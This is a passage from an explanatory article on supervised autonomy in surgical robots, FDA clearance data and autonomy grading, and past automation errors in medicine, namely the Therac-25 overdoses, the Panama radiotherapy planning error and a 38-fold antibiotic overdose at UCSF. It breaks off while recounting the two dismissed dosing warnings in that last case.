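# Robotic surgery under clinician supervision: past automation errors and the stepwise introduction of autonomy

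## Surgical robots, levels of autonomy and what supervision means

A surgical robot uses computer-controlled motors to hold, aim or move a surgical instrument. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (Medmarc, 2026), an insurer's blog post, dates the first US use to a hip replacement in Sacramento, California, in 1992. A year later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medical device in the United States, cleared its first surgical robot. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as AESOP, an arm that positioned the camera during an operation. The best-known robot today is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports almost 7,000 da Vinci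 robots installed worldwide and more than 10 million procedures done with them.

Nearly all of these machines leave every decision and movement to the surgeon. Engineers would like to pass some of that work to the robot. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on automated kidney surgery, gives the usual reasons: results still depend heavily on the surgeon's skill, and working from a console reduces fatigue but doesn't eliminate it. Most proposals keep a clinician in charge who watches the robot and can stop it. Medicine relied on the same arrangement with radiation machines in the 1980s and later with hospital prescribing software, and patients were harmed while qualified people were at the controls. How well supervision protects a patient depends on which errors the clinician can catch in time, which varies greatly with what the robot does.

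### Copying the hand, carrying out a plan, choosing the next step

The da Vinci is a teleoperated robot, meaning that its instruments follow the surgeon's hand movements at a console and stop when the surgeon's hands stop. Its software can scale the movements down, but it does not plan any movements.

TSolution One, a surgical robot made by the US company Think Surgical, uses software to plan each patient's hip or knee operation. The surgeon makes the main decisions and approves the plan before cutting starts. The robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.

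A third kind of robot would decide what to do next during the operation, such as where to put the next stitch or whether to stop and deal with bleeding. Parts of this exist in laboratories. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, notes that experimental robots have joined bowel and completed other soft-tissue tasks under supervision and in controlled conditions, but that this does not amount to managing an operation or a patient. Soft tissue is the main obstacle. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, but soft tissue shifts and stretches when an instrument touches it (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026, *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*). A robot therefore has to keep correcting its movements and force as it works.

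### Four functions and six levels

In 2017, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, published a technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, that breaks autonomy into four functions. Nagy and Haidegger list them as generating an option, selecting an option, executing it and monitoring it. An option is a possible course of action, such as one way of shaping a thigh bone to take an implant. In that example, generating means coming up with possible ways to shape the bone, selecting means choosing one, executing means doing the cutting, and monitoring means checking that the cutting is going as intended. The surgeon may perform some of these functions and the machine others.

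Wang and colleagues propose a robot assistant that would divide the work in this way during endoscopic surgery, in which the surgeon operates through a narrow opening using a camera. The robot would suggest movements, track the tissue and tools, and carry out small manoeuvres within fixed safety limits. The surgeon would choose the task and could override the robot at any moment. The robot would also make some choices, but only among low-level movements within limits the surgeon had approved beforehand.

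Most papers reduce the four functions to one grade from 0 to 5. Yang (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the original scale for medical robots in general, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to surgery. The table follows their definitions.

| Level | Generating and selecting the plan | Executing and monitoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Ordinary hand-held instruments |
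| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon, while the robot steadies, guides or limits the movement | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon supplies the details and selects the task | Robot, for that preprogrammed task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot proposes plans for this patient; surgeon selects or revises | Robot | TSolution One |
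| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot generates and selects; surgeon approves | Robot, which also makes minor changes to the plan and may ask the surgeon to step in | None cleared |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot, with no approval needed | Robot, in all conditions | None cleared |

A surgeon may supervise at any of these levels, including the last, but the levels differ in whether the operation depends on that supervision. A level 4 robot must be able to finish even if the surgeon never intervenes, and a level 5 robot must also handle every complication without help.

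### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

Lee and colleagues aimed to grade every surgical robot with an FDA clearance from 2015 to 2023. They downloaded the FDA's records for its two usual routes to market and searched its register of device models, first in March 2023 and again that December. A single researcher screened 37,981 records and assessed 6,445 full-text documents by hand. Of those documents, 1,620 covered only 49 different robots, because a manufacturer files again each time it modifies a product.

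Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None was higher. The level 3 robots mill bone for hip and knee implants, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared two of these product lines in 2011 and the third in 2015, and no line first cleared after that reached level 3. The 2011 versions may have been less capable, since Lee and colleagues grouped older models with their successors and graded each line by its highest capability. The level 2 robots were mostly newer, with three of the four dating from 2017 or later.

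Only 19 of the 49 robots (39%) had clinical testing data in their public FDA records: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Most did not need such data, because 44 of the 49 reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which rests on substantial equivalence to a device already legally sold. The other five took the De Novo route, for devices with no such predecessor. The 30 robots without clinical data in their records may still have been tested in trials.

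The grades are somewhat uncertain because they are based on FDA summaries and on manufacturers' and distributors' websites. They reflect how companies described their robots, and nobody checked them against use in an operating room. For three robots, including the level 3 hair transplant robot, the website advertised machine learning that did not appear in the FDA summary.

The count also depends on how a robot is defined. Lee and colleagues required a motorised part that operates an instrument inside the body, so they excluded radiation machines, focused ultrasound and navigation systems that only show the surgeon where an instrument is. Those devices can injure patients through much the same mixture of software faults and human error as surgical robots.

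People still use this count. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, and *The robotic PIANO* both rely on it. But MedTech Dive's *5 robotic surgery trends to watch in 2026* (2026) reports FDA decisions in favour of robots from Medtronic and CMR Surgical in December 2025, and RAPS's *Recon*, a regulatory news briefing, reports one for a general surgery robot from Johnson & Johnson in 2026. So 49 is now too low, and the percentages may also have shifted.

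### Is a bone-milling robot at level 2, 3 or 4?

Specialists disagree on how to apply the scale, most clearly for robots that cut bone to an approved plan. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3. Nagy and Haidegger had earlier put ROBODOC, which drills bone for hip replacements, at level 4. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, published in July 2026, puts dental robots that drill the jaw to a plan at level 2, even those that move to the drilling site on their own.

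Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) assign the highest levels of autonomy in *Surgery 4.0*, a perspective article that promotes a French programme for digital operating rooms. They place bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They write that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at level 5 "in all but name", because they sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery*, published eight months earlier, lists levels 4 and 5 as not in clinical use.

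Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups emphasize different functions among the four. Gumbs and colleagues look at execution, and rate autonomy as high because the machine removes the tissue. Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the plan and who settles on it. That criterion only weakly separates levels 3 and 4, since a surgeon who accepts the software's first proposal unchanged has done little more than approve it. The levels differ more clearly after cutting begins. A level 4 robot monitors the surgical site, adjusts its plan and can finish alone, and a mill that runs through a programmed sequence does not fit that description. Level 3 therefore seems the better grade. Even that may be generous, because Lee and colleagues define level 3 to include updating the plan during surgery, and their entry for TSolution One does not mention such updating.

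The autonomy level assigned to a device affects what we can conclude from past experience with it. Gumbs and colleagues conclude that autonomous devices are already accepted in several specialties. If bone milling is level 4, years of hip and knee operations are evidence in favour of level 4 robots generally. If it belongs at level 2 or 3, we can learn from those years about machines that follow a fixed plan in rigid tissue, but very little about a robot that revises its plan while stitching bowel.

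Nagy and Haidegger expect liability to shift from the surgeon towards the manufacturer as a robot's level of autonomy rises. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that the FDA would treat levels 4 and 5 as high-risk devices and require its strictest form of approval. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that every robot it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control, but seven of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues counted do not fit that description. In September 2026 the agency published draft guidance which, by Medmarc's account, covers robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision and excludes autonomous ones. It is unclear where this would place a bone mill, which is supervised but, if Gumbs and colleagues are right, also autonomous.

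None of these grades measures danger. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure, since a level 1 robot working beside a major artery can do far more harm than a level 3 robot collecting hair follicles. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review from July 2026, proposes replacing the single label with separate descriptions of what the robot can do, what its software recommends, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and is accountable for it.

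### What a supervising clinician can do

Clinician supervision means that a qualified person watches the machine, can stop it or take over, and is responsible for the result. How much protection this gives depends on what the clinician can see, how much time they have to react, and whether anyone can undo the action.

Nagy and Haidegger use a standard division of situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. A surgeon at a da Vinci console can project the next movement with almost no effort, because the surgeon is the one making it. A surgeon watching a robot cut may see the tool clearly but be unable to tell whether a movement is wrong until the tool has made it. Some faults also don't show on the display. For example, if the software has misjudged where the bone lies, the display can look correct while the cutter is in the wrong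 place.

Whether a surgeon can intervene in time depends partly on how far the tool travels before it halts. A tool moving at speed *v* travels *v* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂), where *t*₁ is the time the surgeon needs to notice the problem and press stop, and *t*₂ is the time the machine then needs to stop the tool. For example, at 10 millimetres per second and a total delay of one second, the tool travels another 10 millimetres, which is too far in many parts of the body.

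After a robot stops, somebody still has to finish the operation. The handover is the moment when control passes from machine to clinician, or back. If the robot starts it, the robot must detect that something is wrong, call the surgeon and give up control safely. If the surgeon starts it, the robot must yield as quickly as possible. Nagy and Haidegger found that studies of automated surgical tasks rarely test either kind of handover. They also warn that a surgeon's awareness may drop while the robot works, and that surgeons who rely on automation may lose the skill they need when it fails, especially if failures are rare.

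A surgeon can move a badly placed camera back and can usually take out a bad stitch, though this takes time and damages some tissue, but nobody can put back milled bone or withdraw a dose of radiation. This is a good argument for robots that carry out an approved plan, because the surgeon can correct mistakes in the plan before they harm the patient. However, checking the plan cannot reveal errors that occur while the robot carries it out, such as losing track of the bone ten minutes later.

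Automation bias and alert fatigue weaken supervision even when clinicians have enough information and time to act. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. Designers have to balance the two, because adding warnings is the obvious way to counter automation bias, but adding too many causes alert fatigue.

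Yang expected the risk of harmful malfunction to rise as robots do more of the perceiving, deciding and acting with less human oversight. As a sensible minimum response, *The robotic PIANO* says that the manufacturer or hospital should state, for each automated function, the conditions it needs, how it can fail, how handover works, who may override it and which person is accountable.

### What adverse event reports can show

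Because these robots undergo so little clinical testing before sale, much of what is known about their failures comes from adverse event reports, which are notices to a regulator that a device malfunctioned or a patient was harmed. US manufacturers must file them for deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred, and the FDA publishes them in its MAUDE database. FDAnews' *FDA Seeks to Build Risk-Benefit Database for Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* reported that the agency had issued a safety communication saying it monitors such events with surgical robots.

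These reports are useful for learning that a type of failure occurs. If a dozen reports from different hospitals describe an instrument tip breaking off inside a patient, there is strong reason to examine the instrument. Even a single detailed report can reveal a fault that never appeared in testing.

Adverse event reports do not establish what caused an injury. The person filing may not know the cause, may not have been in the operating room, or may have an interest in blaming the device or the surgeon. The reports also do not show how often problems occur, because the database does not record how many operations went well. If reports about a robot double in a year, the robot may have become less safe, surgeons may have used it twice as often, or a lawsuit may have prompted people to report old cases. For the same reasons, the number of reports cannot show which of two robots is safer.

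The database is also incomplete for judging supervision, because US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. It may omit cases in which a surgeon noticed a cutter drifting, stopped it and finished by hand, but it probably includes those in which the surgeon noticed too late.

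## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, three of whom died of the effects. A trained operator was at the controls every time. No official inquiry investigated the accidents, so Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They could not get detailed records of how the manufacturer wrote and tested the software, so their account is stronger on events in the hospitals than on those inside the company.

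### The two beams and the turntable

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had a commercial version ready in late 1982 and installed eleven machines.

The Therac-25 had two modes. In electron mode, for shallow tumours, the electrons went straight into the patient, and magnets swept the narrow beam to spread it to a safe intensity. In X-ray mode, for deeper tumours, the electrons hit a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current of electron mode.

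A turntable rotated the parts for each mode into the beam's path. Each set had its own ion chamber, the sensor that measures the dose. A third position held only a mirror, which reflected a light onto the patient to show the operator where the beam would fall. It had no ion chamber because the beam was supposed to be off. The main danger was that the accelerator could run at X-ray current while the target and filter were out of the beam's path, giving the patient a concentrated electron beam many times too strong.

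Manufacturers traditionally used interlocks, devices or checks that prevent a machine from acting in an unsafe state. The Therac-20, an earlier model that AECL had developed with the French company CGR, had mechanical interlocks and separate electronic circuits that monitored the electron beam. It could work without its computer, which had been added for convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose not to duplicate all of the older hardware protection. The software moved the turntable and also checked that it was in the right place by reading three switches. A single programming error could therefore create a dangerous state and prevent the machine from detecting it.

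One programmer wrote this software over several years, reusing code from earlier models. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, but said under questioning that he meant hours of use.

### The six accidents

The first overdose happened on June 3, 1985 in Marietta, Georgia, where a 61-year-old woman was having electron treatment near her collarbone after breast cancer surgery. She felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her, but the technician said this was impossible. About two weeks later Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, saw red skin on her back that matched a patch on her front, as though something had burned through her. He later estimated the dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads (then the usual unit of absorbed radiation), compared with around 200 in a normal treatment. Still asked AECL whether the machine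 could run in electron mode without spreading the beam, and its engineers told him three days later that it could not. The function that printed treatment data was off, so there is no paper record of the session. The woman lost her breast and the use of her arm.

On July 26, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a 40-year-old woman's treatment for cervical cancer. The display showed an "H-tilt" error, a treatment pause and no dose. The operator kept pressing P, for "proceed", until the machine shut down completely after the fifth pause. A technician found nothing wrong, and staff treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the woman had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement if she had lived.

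AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected one of the turntable switches, improved the way the computer read them, and told hospitals that the change made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In its report to the FDA, the company admitted that it could not be sure of the cause.

In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment. The staff X-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote to the hospital in February that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Nobody has a reliable figure for her dose, but the hospital later concluded that it was much lower than in the second Yakima accident. She survived with some scarring and minor disability.

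The best-documented accidents took place at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator was preparing a man for electron treatment of his upper back. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, moved the cursor up to change the entry to "e" for electrons, and pressed return through the remaining fields until the screen showed "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", and the dose display read 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator could neither see nor hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre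 across. The patient died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day without producing a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found no evidence of one. According to the hospital physicist, they also told him that they knew of no other overexposures.

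Three weeks later, on April 11, the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and this time she heard him moaning over the repaired intercom. He died on May 1. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, had taken the machine out of service immediately after the accident and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the malfunction occurred only if she edited the prescription quickly. AECL again failed to reproduce the error until Hager explained the timing. It then measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

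The last accident happened in Yakima on January 17, 1987. The patient was due to receive 86 rads. The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the command to return it to the treatment position, saw "beam ready" on the console and turned the beam on. The display showed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused, he pressed P, and it paused again. AECL estimated from measurements that each attempt delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose.

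### How the software missed an edit at Tyler

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks concurrently, and they shared memory without properly coordinating when each one read or wrote it. This allowed race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of such operations. A race condition contributed to the overdoses at Tyler.

1. The operator entered "x" and moved the cursor to the bottom line of the screen. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable and set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
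2. The data-entry task read one of the two bytes, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and sent them to the accelerator. It then started setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line. The keyboard task stored the new mode.
4. A separate task read the other byte and turned the turntable to the electron position.
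5. The data-entry task was supposed to check for edits while it waited for the magnets. But it did so only while a second flag was set, and a delay routine cleared that flag the first time it ran, although several magnets remained to be set. The task ignored any edit after that point.
6. Once the magnets were ready, the program moved on to its final checks. It treated the prescription as complete because the cursor had reached the bottom line once, whether or not the operator had edited anything since.

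The screen and the turntable were now in electron mode, while the accelerator still had its X-ray settings. The software apparently did not check that these settings matched. The fault occurred only when an operator typed quickly, and operators became faster with practice.

This explanation comes from AECL's own description to the FDA, and Leveson and Turner note that it leaves some questions open. The trigger is not in doubt, because Hager learned to produce Malfunction 54 at will. To correct the fault, AECL made the program keep checking for edits until all the magnets were set and added a variable to show whether the cursor was still on the bottom line.

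### Why the Therac-20 blew fuses instead

The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault. Frank Borger was a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago that used one for teaching. He had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when a new class of students arrived, then hardly at all for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that certain ways of editing the prescription caused these failures. Students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so they triggered the fault far more often than experienced staff.

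No patient was hurt, because the protective circuits worked independently of the computer and kept the beam from turning on. This is about as close as medicine comes to a controlled comparison of the two designs. The fault was a nuisance that nobody traced for years when hardware interlocks were present, but it killed two people in Tyler when they were absent.

### How a counter returned to zero at Yakima

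The second Yakima accident had a different cause. While the operator finished positioning a patient, the program looped through a set-up routine several hundred times. The routine used a variable called Class3, in which zero meant that everything was consistent and any other value meant that a second task had to check the turntable's position.

The routine added 1 to Class3 on every pass, though the programmer could have set it to a fixed value such as 1. Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went from 255 back to 0. On those passes the second task read a zero and skipped the position check. With no fault recorded, the program could go ahead with treatment.

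The overdose occurred because the operator gave the "set" command at the moment Class3 was zero. The turntable was still in the mirror position, and the accelerator fired its full 25-million-volt beam with neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place. A small correction made the program assign Class3 a fixed non-zero value on each pass.

An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident had probably happened in the same way. The two accidents closely resemble each other, since in both the machine ran for about five seconds and displayed no dose. If the official was right, AECL had fixed the wrong part when it improved the switches. Nobody has established which fault, if any, caused the Marietta overdose or the first one in Yakima.

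### What the operators could have caught

No operator could have prevented the first burst at Tyler. The machine cut the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and by then it had delivered a dangerous dose. In Yakima in 1987, the operator had several seconds, but he saw nothing on the display that gave him reason to act. He could have prevented the second burst, which roughly doubled the dose.

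The display was misleading because of how the machine measured radiation. At Tyler, the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the ion chambers, which gave a low reading. In the mirror position, no ion chamber was in the beam. An operator who saw a dose of 6 units out of 202 would naturally conclude that the patient needed more.

The error message "Malfunction 54" meant that the dose had been either too high or too low, but the operator's manual did not explain the codes. According to Leveson's *Safeware* (1995), AECL had expected to use these messages only during development. The machine also classed the fault as a pause, which the operator could clear with one key, rather than a suspension, which required a full reset. Operators saw such pauses often. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator testified that she had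 become insensitive to them, an example of alert fatigue. Her instructors had also told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL's risk analysis supported that belief. In 1983 the company drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysis left out programming errors because the company assumed that testing had reduced them. It did include the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy, given as 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode, given as 4 in a billion. AECL justified neither number, and both apparently referred to hardware failures.

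Such figures make little sense for a programming error. A switch may fail at random, but the editing fault occurred whenever someone typed certain keys at a certain speed. The figures still influenced people. The Yakima physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose in 1985 because AECL claimed to have made the machine so much safer.

Hospitals might have recognised the pattern if they had known about each other's accidents. AECL wrote to US hospitals in August 1985 asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention in the letter that a patient had been injured. US law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such injuries to the FDA, a gap that Congress closed in 1990. The FDA learned of the Marietta accident only after those in Tyler. Much of what the hospitals eventually learned came from talking to one another.

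### The corrective action plan

AECL first addressed the editing fault four days after the second Tyler accident, in a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. On May 2, 1986, the agency declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a corrective action plan.

The plan took more than a year and five revisions, while hospitals kept treating patients with the machine. The FDA repeatedly asked for a test plan and software documentation, but AECL had little to send. AECL's quality assurance manager later said that the changes designed after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 accident, but they had not yet been installed. In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and the restriction lasted until August.

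The final plan, from July 1987, corrected both known faults and made 23 other software changes. Any fault in the dose measurement would now suspend treatment, and the operator would have to re-enter the whole prescription. Clear messages replaced the numbered codes. The most important additions were in hardware:

- a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did
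- a separate sensor that showed the turntable's position
- interlocks that blocked the beam if the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions, or if the X-ray target and filter were missing in X-ray mode

A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended the separate position sensor in September 1985, sixteen months before the last accident. The sensor would probably have prevented that accident if it had been connected to an interlock, because the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable had moved correctly to the electron position but the beam settings were wrong. The single-pulse circuit covered errors in the beam settings.

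Ed Miller, the FDA official responsible for enforcing standards, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem. He was confident only that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if another appeared.

### Was it a software bug?

People often attribute the Therac-25 accidents to a programming error and missing interlocks, which is roughly right. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), for example, describes AECL as having removed the hardware interlocks and relied on the computer to shut the machine down. However, the machine did keep an interlock system that could cut the power after a hardware malfunction. In at least four of the six accidents the machine stopped itself, but it did so too late and then allowed the operator to continue.

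Leveson and Turner blame several causes rather than a single one, including overconfidence in software, poor engineering practice, unrealistic risk assessment and the company's failure to follow up reports of injuries. The evidence mostly supports them. The two known faults account for only three of the six accidents, and correcting the editing fault would not have prevented the 1987 accident in Yakima. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault, but it injured no one.

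The missing hardware interlocks would have prevented most or all of the injuries, but their absence does not explain why the accidents continued for nineteen months. They continued that long because AECL dismissed Still's question, blamed a switch without proof, and told two hospitals that it knew of no similar injuries.

Leveson and Turner seem too lenient in calling the operator interface a side issue. The P key allowed a second burst in at least two accidents, and Canadian regulators had asked AECL in November 1985 to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

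In *Safeware*, Leveson also separates reliability from safety. The software was very reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as proof that it was safe. But a long record of successful use shows only that a fault is rare under the conditions so far, not how much harm it will do or what will happen when operators become faster or the hardware changes.

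In *The Therac-25* (2017), a retrospective on the accidents, Leveson found limited progress. Engineers still replaced hardware protection with software, and companies still blamed operators for design faults. In some newer safety-critical systems that Leveson had reviewed, an operator could switch off an alarm and the next person would see no sign that it was off. For every software-related accident Leveson had studied over 30 years, somebody had produced a probability calculation to show that it could not happen. These are one expert's observations, not a survey, and accident investigators see only the systems that failed. Leveson's advice that a machine should be easy to put into a safe state and hard to put into a dangerous one is still useful, and the Therac-25's P key violated it by making a dangerous state easy to enter.

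### Panama, 2000 and 2001

Fourteen years after the last Therac-25 accident, doctors at the National Oncology Institute in Panama discovered that they had been overdosing patients for seven months. The error came from separate planning software, made by the US company Multidata, which calculated how long each treatment should last. The treatment machine was working correctly, but physicists had copied the times from the software's printout onto the patients' charts.

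The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of experts and published their findings in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). Doctors place metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue, and the physicists traced the outline of each block into the software, which accepted four at most. When one doctor wanted five, the physicists at first left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that they could enter all the blocks as one by tracing the inner edges in one loop and then the outer edges in another.

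If the two loops ran in opposite directions, the calculated time was essentially correct. If they ran in the same direction, it was about twice as long as it should have been. The software gave no warning and drew the same diagram of the blocks as for correct entries. The IAEA team got the same error when they traced one small block this way, so it did not depend on the number of blocks. The manual did not explain how to trace blocks, but it stated that the calculation was the same whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise, which could easily have reassured a physicist who wondered about the direction.

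Several checks failed to find the problem. Two physicists checked that each number had been copied correctly, but neither recalculated the treatment time by hand. In November 2000 doctors noticed unusually persistent diarrhoea in some patients, and the physicists reviewed the charts but found nothing wrong. Outside auditors had not been told about the new method, so in February 2001 they tested the planning software with a single block and found it accurate to about 2%. The physicists did not identify the cause until March.

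The institute identified 28 overexposed patients. When the IAEA team visited in May 2001, eight had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. By September 2005, 23 had died, at least 18 of them from radiation effects (Borrás, 2006, *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*).

Regular calibration and outside audits had made the treatment machine trustworthy, but nobody checked the treatment-planning software with the same care. As with the Therac-25, the program accepted a sequence of inputs that its makers had not foreseen and displayed a result that looked normal. Again, the patients' injuries were the first sign of trouble, and staff took months to act on them. The hospital also did not require staff to test a new procedure before using it on patients.

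Clinicians had a better chance of catching the error in Panama than with the Therac-25, because the Panamanian physicists could have found it with a short manual calculation, while the Tyler operator had no way to measure the dose. The software's manual told users to verify its results independently. A court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison, and they appealed. Borrás also records that the FDA obtained an injunction in 2003 to stop Multidata from making and distributing radiation therapy devices in the United States. Both the users and the manufacturer could have prevented the overdoses, but a warning in the software would have been the more dependable safeguard. The hospital was treating 70 to 80 patients a day, often with only a technologist present in the evening, and staff with that workload are likely to skip a check that they have to find time for.

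## A 39-fold overdose and other dosing errors made through hospital computers

In Panama, physicists copied a wrong number from a computer onto paper charts, but a modern US hospital may not use paper at all. Clinicians type prescriptions and other orders into software called an order entry system, which sends each prescription to the pharmacy and then to the nurse who gives the drug. Most of these systems include clinical decision support, software that suggests, calculates or checks clinical decisions such as doses. It displays a warning if a dose looks too high or two drugs interact, and the clinician can then change the order or override the warning.

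Hospitals hoped these systems would prevent mistakes. Paper prescriptions were often illegible, and an order could go through up to 50 steps before the drug reached the patient. The 50-step figure comes from the physician Robert Wachter and is cited in *How does a 16-year-old boy receive 38 times the normal dose* (2015), by the surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel. In the 2015 Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*, Wachter estimated that 10% of US hospitals and doctors' offices worked digitally in 2008 and probably more than 70% by 2015, after the federal government had put $30 billion into the effort.

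Wachter ran the medical service at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where one of the best-documented dosing errors of this period happened. The hospital decided to be open about the error, and he interviewed the clinicians involved. Nearly every published version goes back to his account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He was also describing his own institution, though his account is hardly flattering to it.

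### How one tablet became 38½

In July 2013 Pablo Garcia, aged 16, went into UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections. The staff knew that he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day.

Doctors usually calculate children's doses from body weight. *Weighty Mistake*, a case study from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), says each child under 40 kilograms needs an individual calculation. Garcia was just under that limit, at about 85 pounds (38.6 kilograms) according to *The Patient*, a chapter of Wachter's book *The Digital Doctor*. The resident, a doctor in specialist training, therefore entered her first order in milligrams per kilogram.

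The pharmacist asked her to change the order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. As Salber (2015) explains in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of Wachter's book, the hospital had set up the software to keep whichever unit the doctor had used last. The resident typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied by his weight:

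160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg ≈ 6,170 mg

6,170 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet ≈ 38½ tablets

Septra combines two drugs, and doctors measure the dose by one of them, trimethoprim. A double-strength tablet contains 160 milligrams of it, according to a UCSF dosing guide. The intended dose was one tablet, so an order for 160 milligrams per kilogram came to one tablet for each kilogram of the boy's weight. Many accounts round the number of tablets up to 39.

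Unlike the Therac-25's software, this software did its arithmetic correctly. The mistake was in a setting next to the number, and a doctor who had just agreed on "160" with a pharmacist had little reason to check it.

### The two warnings

The software detected the overdose and displayed a warning when the resident signed the order, but she dismissed it. ALiEM, an education site for emergency physicians, says that the warning described the dose as much too high and that she probably overrode it because most of the alerts she had seen before were unnecessary. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* says that colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts.

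The order then went to the pharmacist, because no prescription at UCSF could go straight from a doctor to a nurse. *The Pharmacist*, another chapter of Wachter's book, describes how a clinical pharmacist had to approve every order for the children's wards. The pharmacist who received this order also saw a warning and dismissed it. He was working in a cramped room with three other pharmacists, and alerts appeared for about half of the medications.

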